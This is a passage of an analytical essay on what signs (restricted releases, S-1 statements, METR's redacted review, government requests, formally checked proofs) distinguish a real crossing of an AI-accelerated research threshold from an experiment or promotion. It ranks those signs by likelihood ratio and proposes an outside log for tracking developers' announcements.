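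Anthropic restricted access to its model when it had made a real advance, but the restriction was not good evidence of one at the time. The sales it lost could not be recovered, but it lost them for only nine weeks, because it put a model of the same class on general sale on 9 June, with added safeguards. A company with a much less impressive model might give up nine weeks of sales for that much attention, and one short of chips might restrict access for that reason alone.

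Restricting a model also frees computing power for other uses. On 7 August OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, Astra's computing power in the research workloads OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the computing power this freed. These figures cover research rather than sales, but they suggest that a developer can give up much less by holding a model back than it appears to.

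The sacrifice would be more convincing if it continued while competitors were selling something similar.

### Statements with legal consequences

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the document American companies must register before selling shares to the public. In it, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its shares began trading nine days later.

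Investors who buy shares in an initial public offering can sue over a false or misleading S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and US law's special protection for forecasts does not cover these offerings. A company can amend the document, but the old version remains public. A claim in an S-1 is therefore more serious than one in a blog post, and no company would need to mention an ordinary experiment there.

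However, a company that conceals a danger is much easier to sue than one that warns of a danger that never arrives. It would also be hard to prove that Anthropic did not really expect faster progress. Its statement about what it expected therefore carries little legal risk, whether or not its current models have crossed a threshold. A sworn statement that it had observed the crossing would be much stronger evidence.

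Outside scrutiny may have prompted the filing as much as securities law did. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. It gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Five days before the amended filing, METR published the review in which it called a crossing plausible, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

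### Secrecy and state action

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training, headcount and AI use. They concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. The public can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions existed. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

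Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted material contains a stronger case, and wants Congress to subpoena the full report. That may be right, but even METR found much of the hidden evidence ambiguous, and any company would hide useful trade secrets from its competitors whether or not it had crossed a threshold. Redacting a document also takes almost no effort. This year's methods will be less valuable to competitors once they have found their own, so it would be informative if Anthropic still refused to release the material in two years.

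A government's actions are better evidence than a developer's claims because the government isn't selling the model. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

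The agency employs cryptographers who can judge such findings, so it may be reacting to something outsiders can't see, as Moscow was in October 1973. It may also be nervous or want to protect its own methods. The report is good evidence against mere promotion, because a company could fake it only by planting a story that the agency could then deny. It is much weaker evidence against an experiment, because one dangerous result would be enough to cause the request, even if the models found it once in a thousand attempts and could not do so again.

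### Results that require the ability

A computer-checked proof is written in a formal language so that a program can verify every step, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a proof that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, and a formal version passed the checkers. The only obvious way to fake such a result is secret human help, which is unlikely because experts had failed for decades.

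Mathematical proofs deserve less trust when a proof checker hasn't verified them. OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October, with formal versions of many of them. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. A proof checker would catch an error like that if the formal version states the right theorem.

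A proof is permanent, but it shows only that the model succeeded once. A company that solves one problem out of 1,000 can publish the same paper as a company that solves one out of two. Observers need to know how many attempts the model made, how much computing it used and how much human help it had to tell an experiment from a lasting ability.

None of the three leading developers' policies has a threshold for mathematics. The equivalent for cyberattacks would be a series of working exploits against well-defended software, confirmed by its maintainers. For automated research, it would be a series of better training methods that the model finds and another laboratory could reproduce. Companies have good commercial reasons not to publish such methods, so outsiders are least likely to see the result that would prove the most about automated research.

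### A ranking

The percentages below are guesses about a threshold for automated research. Each is the chance that observers with reasonable access would see the sign within six months of an announcement. A promotion is an advertised result that crosses no threshold. The last column gives the smaller of two likelihood ratios, crossing versus experiment and crossing versus promotion, because a sign is weak evidence of a crossing if either alternative explains it well.

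| Sign | Experiment | Promotion | Crossing | Smaller ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the human fallback | 2% | 4% | 40% | 10 |
| Repeated results that others have checked | 10% | 5% | 70% | 7 |
| Six months of heavy spending across the company | 10% | 15% | 80% | 5.3 |
| Restrictive action by a government | 4% | 2% | 15% | 3.8 |
| A legally binding statement of an observed crossing | 3% | 8% | 25% | 3.1 |
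| Revenue given up | 5% | 15% | 35% | 2.3 |
| Redactions | 40% | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| A record benchmark score | 60% | 90% | 95% | 1.1 |

Suppose an analyst initially assigns a 50 percent chance to an experiment, 40 percent to a promotion and 10 percent to a crossing. A record score raises the chance of a crossing to 13 percent, forgone revenue to 29 percent, and loss of the human fallback to 61 percent.

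No company clearly showed the best sign on this list in 2026. Its absence is weak evidence against a crossing, since by these guesses six in ten crossings would not produce it in time. For a cyberattack threshold, checked results should come first, because a model could cross it without anyone relying on the model.

An analyst also should not multiply all these ratios together. If Anthropic's leaders believe that progress has accelerated, that belief could lead to a restricted model, a sentence in an S-1 and a heavily redacted report. Those would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

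### Overstating to investors, understating to regulators

One objection is that a company's signals are worthless because it has reasons to both overstate and understate its progress. Investors pay more for a company whose models seem about to transform research, but that company also faces more burdens from regulators and its own safety policy. Anthropic has a further interest in showing rapid acceleration, because such evidence supports the call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development at the frontier.

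The objection is a good reason to discount company announcements, but the two motives seldom apply equally to the same statement. OpenAI gives investors unwelcome news when it publishes a 25 percent success rate for one kind of coding, and a company that concedes a threshold applies accepts extra obligations. Such admissions deserve more weight than claims that suit the audience. An analyst can also compare what one company tells different audiences about the same period, as METR did with the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report.

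Anthropic's S-1 is hard to classify on this test. The admission in it created obligations under the company's own policy, but Anthropic was also telling prospective investors that progress was accelerating.

Steps such as dropping human review rank higher because they mostly avoid the problem. They have the same consequences whoever is watching, and they do real damage if the model is not good enough. However, a company could also take these steps because it has sincerely misjudged its own model.

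### What to record now

Companies are beginning to publish suitable figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three, covering how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that number. OpenAI says it will keep tracking its own measures but has set no date for another update. Someone outside should therefore keep a log, starting with every major model announcement and not only the alarming ones. For each announcement it should include:

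- the exact wording of the threshold on that date, since companies revise their definitions
- a probability for each of the three explanations, written down before any later evidence arrives
- monthly spending on agents, at cost as well as at list price, and success rates on a set of tasks that does not change
- which teams stopped reviewing AI work, who moved to other jobs, and what happened to output during outages
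- the dates on which a company restricted a model and then released it, and whether competitors were selling an equivalent
- each change of wording between drafts of a legal filing
- what a company redacted, and when it agrees to release it
- government requests, with a note of whether anyone confirmed them
- the attempts, computing cost and human help behind each published result, including results later withdrawn

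The log should distinguish signs that observers looked for and did not find from signs they could not have seen. It should also record when a company stops publishing a figure.

Somebody then has to decide which announcements marked real crossings without using the signs in the table, or the test of the ranking will be circular. An evaluator with METR's level of access could make that judgment a year later from internal records of how fast the models improved. For years, there will probably be too few real crossings to test the fourth column of the table. Experiments and promotions are common enough to test the second and third columns much sooner. If observers follow 100 experiments and find that ten of the companies had given up their human fallback, the guess of 2 percent is wrong and that sign should no longer rank at the top.
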